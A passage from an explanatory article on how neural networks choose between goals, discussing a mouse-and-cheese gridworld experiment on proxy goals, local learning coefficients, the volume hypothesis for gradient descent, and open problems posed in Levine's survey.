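Their experiment puts a mouse and a piece of cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, with more for a shorter route. In a fraction α of episodes the cheese can be anywhere, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

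In the run they describe in most detail, training went through three stages:

1. The mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It still headed for the top-left region, but passed through the cheese if it could do so on the way.
3. It went straight to the cheese.

Regret fell sharply between stages and the estimated LLC rose. In the first stage the LLC was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 runs. The LLC drifted down during the third stage of every run, even though the policy hardly changed, so nearly the same behaviour can have different coefficients at different times.

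"Go to the corner" therefore had a lower measured coefficient than "go to the cheese", as people who worry about simple proxies would expect. But going to the corner earns less reward whenever α is above zero, so the two policies do not perform equally well.

An invented example shows how the formula would weigh them. Suppose the cheese-seeking policy has a λ higher by 50, and ignoring the cheese costs 0.5 units of reward whenever the cheese is somewhere else. If that happens in one episode in a thousand, the regrets differ by 0.0005, and the posterior switches to the cheese-seeking policy after about 1.4 million episodes. If it happens in one in ten thousand, the switch takes about 17 million. If it never happens, the regrets are equal and there is no switch. (The coefficients would also change in that last case, because they depend on which situations can occur.)

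These figures depend on the scale of the reward, so doubling every reward would roughly halve the number of episodes needed. The theorem also requires a separate check for policies that are not the best available, such as heading for the corner. Still, the example shows that rare episodes that separate two goals can overcome a large difference in complexity, but only if training includes enough of them.

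### Does gradient descent choose by volume?

All these odds describe Bayesian learning. Applying them to real networks requires assuming the volume hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose define this as the hypothesis that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions in weight space are the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces.

In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that training is equivalent to drawing weights at random from the prior until a setting fits the data. Scherlis and Belrose call the strongest version they discuss unrealistic. They also distinguish a low-loss region from its basin, which is the set of starting points from which training flows into that region. If training simply moves downhill from a random start, the probability of reaching a solution is, by definition, the volume of its basin. The open question for this version of the hypothesis is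 whether large low-loss regions tend to have large basins.

Random guessing and gradient descent need not favour the same solution. Suppose a single weight starts at a random point between 0 and 1. Solution A has a basin of width 0.9 but a low-loss region of width 0.001, and solution B has a basin of width 0.1 and a low-loss region of width 0.05. Guessing finds B fifty times as often as A, but moving downhill from the starting point finds A nine times as often as B. The LLC and local volume both describe the low-loss region, so a prediction based on either would be B, even though training finds A more often.

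Some evidence supports the volume hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues summarise earlier work which found that random weights are far more likely to produce some functions than others, by orders of magnitude, and that the probability falls roughly exponentially as the function becomes more complex. They therefore treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this bias towards simplicity. Fan and colleagues take earlier experiments to suggest that biases unrelated to gradients explain much of generalisation, though they acknowledge that gradient descent adds its own biases.

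The guessing version is hard to test directly. If each guess succeeds with probability q, the first success takes 1/q guesses on average. That is manageable for a tiny network with a handful of examples, but infeasible for anything like a language model.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the hypothesis can fail. It studies matrix factorisation, in which a network that multiplies matrices together fills in unknown entries of a table. When the network is wide enough compared with its depth, guessing fails to generalise, so gradient descent is necessary.

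For example, when the network is a product of two random matrices, each entry of the product is a sum of as many random terms as the network is wide. In a very wide network, the entries behave almost like independent draws from a bell curve, so keeping only the products that match the known entries gives almost no information about the unknown ones. Gradient descent, by contrast, tends to find a product with a simple pattern. According to the paper, the answer may depend in subtle ways on both width and depth, so its result doesn't settle the question for transformers.

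The pentagon and the hexagon provide another counterexample. Chen and colleagues also trained their network by gradient descent on 1,000 examples. For that many examples, their formula gives posterior odds of about 1,700 to 1 for the hexagon over the pentagon. Several runs reached the pentagon, but they never saw one move on to the hexagon. They suggest that the move may be possible but improbable at each step, for example because of a barrier of higher loss.

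"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" proposes a weaker link, the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*, which states that every transition during training corresponds to a transition in the posterior, though the reverse need not hold. Even if this is true, we can at most learn from the posterior which transitions are possible, not where training will stop.

Grokking also differs from the Bayesian formula in that the solution changes with further training on a fixed number of examples, n, rather than as n grows. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ to explain which solution the posterior prefers and leave the timing of the transition to be explained by the dynamics of training.

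Levine's survey lists the connection between the two kinds of learning as an open problem and suggests starting with deep linear networks. These learn the strongest patterns in the data first, so their loss falls in steps. Levine asks whether a suitable measure of complexity rises as the loss falls. The first difficulty is defining that measure, because the definition of the LLC requires a minimum, and between steps the network sits near a saddle, a point where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

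One candidate in the survey is the exponent that describes how volume scales with ε, where the volume is that of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss, above or below. Suppose a network multiplies its input by ab and the right multiplier is 1, so the loss is (1 − ab)². Near the saddle at a = b = 0, the loss differs from its value at the saddle by about 2|ab|, which gives an exponent of 1. At the minimum, where ab = 1, the exponent is 1/2. The exponent therefore falls along with the loss, so a rising staircase would need a different measure, at least in this case.

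Levine also poses the problem in terms of goals, using a one-dimensional version of CoinRun. A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play, with the coin at the right-hand end in all but a small fraction of episodes, where its position is random. The problem is to calculate the probability that the trained network follows "move right" instead of "go to the coin" when the two require different moves. For a linear policy, the answer depends on how the inputs represent the game, not on the random starting weights. Nobody has found the answer for an ordinary network of finite width, even one with only two hidden neurons.
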